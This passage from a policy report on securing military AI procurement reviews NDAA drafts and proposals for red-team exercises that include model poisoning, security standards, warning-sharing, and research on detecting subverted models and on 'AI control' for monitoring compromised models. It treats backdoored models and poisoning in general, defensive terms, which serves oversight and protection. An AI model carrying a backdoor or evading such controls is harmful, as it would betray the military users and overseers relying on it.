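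The Senate committee's version of the act has sections on supply chain risk information, foreign influence over contractors and a new office to bring together supply chain risk management, according to the contents list in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026). The committee drafts also cover the reporting of AI incidents and weaknesses inside the Pentagon. A separate bill from Senators Todd Young and Mark Kelly would have the National Security Agency write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft and sabotage, according to ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Senate Bill Seeks Enhanced Protection for Sensitive AI Systems*.

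None of this was settled by the autumn. The House passed its version of the act by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, a week after Senate Democrats blocked the Senate version in protest at the war in Iran (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared two separate texts. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, a summary of the Senate's November spending bill, still cites the act by its Senate bill number.

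### Banerjee and Aarne's recommendations

The boldest of Banerjee and Aarne's four proposals is for the government to attack AI companies with their permission. Teams from the intelligence agencies would try to break into the systems where companies train their models. Private specialists would separately try to poison a model on isolated test machines. One or two companies would volunteer at first, and by the third year the exercises could become compulsory for developers with large federal contracts. The proposal is based on Eligible Receiver, a 1997 exercise in which a National Security Agency team used publicly available tools to expose serious weaknesses in military networks. That exercise helped bring about what became US Cyber Command.

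Such exercises would measure whether an honest company's defences worked, which no questionnaire can do. They would need skilled teams and separate computers, and the results would have to stay secret. Banerjee and Aarne say they do not know how to run a realistic exercise for poisoning at the earliest stage of training, where a successful attack could ruin a very expensive model. A hostile supplier might do well, because the exercises test how well a company resists attacks by other people.

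They also want the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write voluntary security standards at three levels. The lowest would protect a model from criminals or insiders with about ten skilled people and up to $1 million, and the highest from a state operation with 1,000 people and close to $1 billion. Contracting officers could then ask for a particular level instead of general assurances. A voluntary standard will have little effect unless buyers insist on it. Many of the protections slow down a company's own researchers, and some needed at the top level do not exist yet.

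The third proposal is a centre where AI companies and security agencies would exchange warnings. It addresses the failure that left Transportation Command unaware of break-ins the FBI knew about. The companies would need legal protection, because sharing technical secrets with competitors can violate antitrust law. The centre would be fairly cheap to run and would mostly help honest suppliers, once one of them had noticed an attack.

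The last proposal is to hire three managers for government research programmes on detecting subverted models, securing the computers that train them, and "AI control". AI control means watching and restricting a model that might be compromised, and requiring separate systems to agree before it does anything serious, so that it can still do useful work. Detection research is the only part of the four proposals that could catch a hostile supplier, because a reliable test of finished weights would not depend on the supplier's honesty. The research will take time, since the government's earlier programme, TrojAI, did not solve the problem for large language models.

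### The industry's proposals

Defence companies are themselves asking for rules. The Internet Security Alliance wants Congress to phase in AI standards for contractors with security clearances, and to require a CMMC-like certificate for AI systems in some contracts. The standards would require companies to vet and isolate the tools they connect to agents, limit each agent's permissions to its task and let them expire. These measures are a sound defence against ordinary lapses and would also reduce the damage from a compromised model.

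The alliance's board also doubts that CMMC has made anyone safer, so it wants the new certificate to have "the outcome measurement CMMC never had", using evidence such as how quickly companies repair flaws and how well they handle incidents. That would be an improvement for common problems, but it would reveal very little about hidden behaviour in a model, because a backdoor causes no incidents until it is triggered.

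Cost is the main obstacle. The alliance warns that small suppliers cannot afford continuous defence with the best AI models, although state-backed intruders can use the same models against them. It suggests loans, tax credits, shared tools and some protection from liability for companies that can demonstrate good controls. Its members would benefit from that money, but their concern about small firms is plausible, since the Pentagon gave cost as its main reason for suspending CMMC's outside assessments.

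### Replaceable models under government control

Another approach is to accept that some bad models will get through and limit the harm they can do. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, March 2026) proposes that armed forces treat a model as a replaceable part. State-owned software would choose which model receives a task, convert the answers to a common format, apply the military's own limits and keep the records. A person with the proper authority would have to approve anything with real consequences. The paper's suggested test for buyers is whether the mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification.

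Wei and Shu had in mind a supplier like Anthropic, which openly restricts what its model may do, but the design would also help against a hostile maker, a poisoned model and a model that had gone wrong by itself. It limits what any model can do without requiring anyone to know what is wrong with it. It would make a bad model quicker to remove, too; the Pentagon expected to need about seven months to move its classified work off Claude.

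The proposal is untested, and Wei and Shu support it only with argument. They withhold the details of the method behind it as a trade secret. Human approval is also a weaker safeguard if a tired officer has dozens of well-written plans to approve. A contractor would very likely build the government's layer of software, and would then need at least as much scrutiny as the companies that make the models.

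In the Maven Smart System, a supplier already owns the layer that Wei and Shu want the state to control. The US military uses this command platform for many targeting operations. It contains language models from several companies, and each model could in principle be replaced. But Palantir owns the platform itself and licenses it to the military, although taxpayers paid for its development, according to *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026).

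Toh and Mullins want the government to rebuild its own ability to develop and maintain this kind of system, beginning with the data that models learn from and analyse. The government would still buy commercial products. They concede that it would have to accept inefficiency and high initial costs while it trained or hired experts, so this is probably the most expensive remedy. It is also hard to combine with Hegseth's timetable, since a department that wants each new model within 30 days will usually find it quicker to let a contractor connect it.
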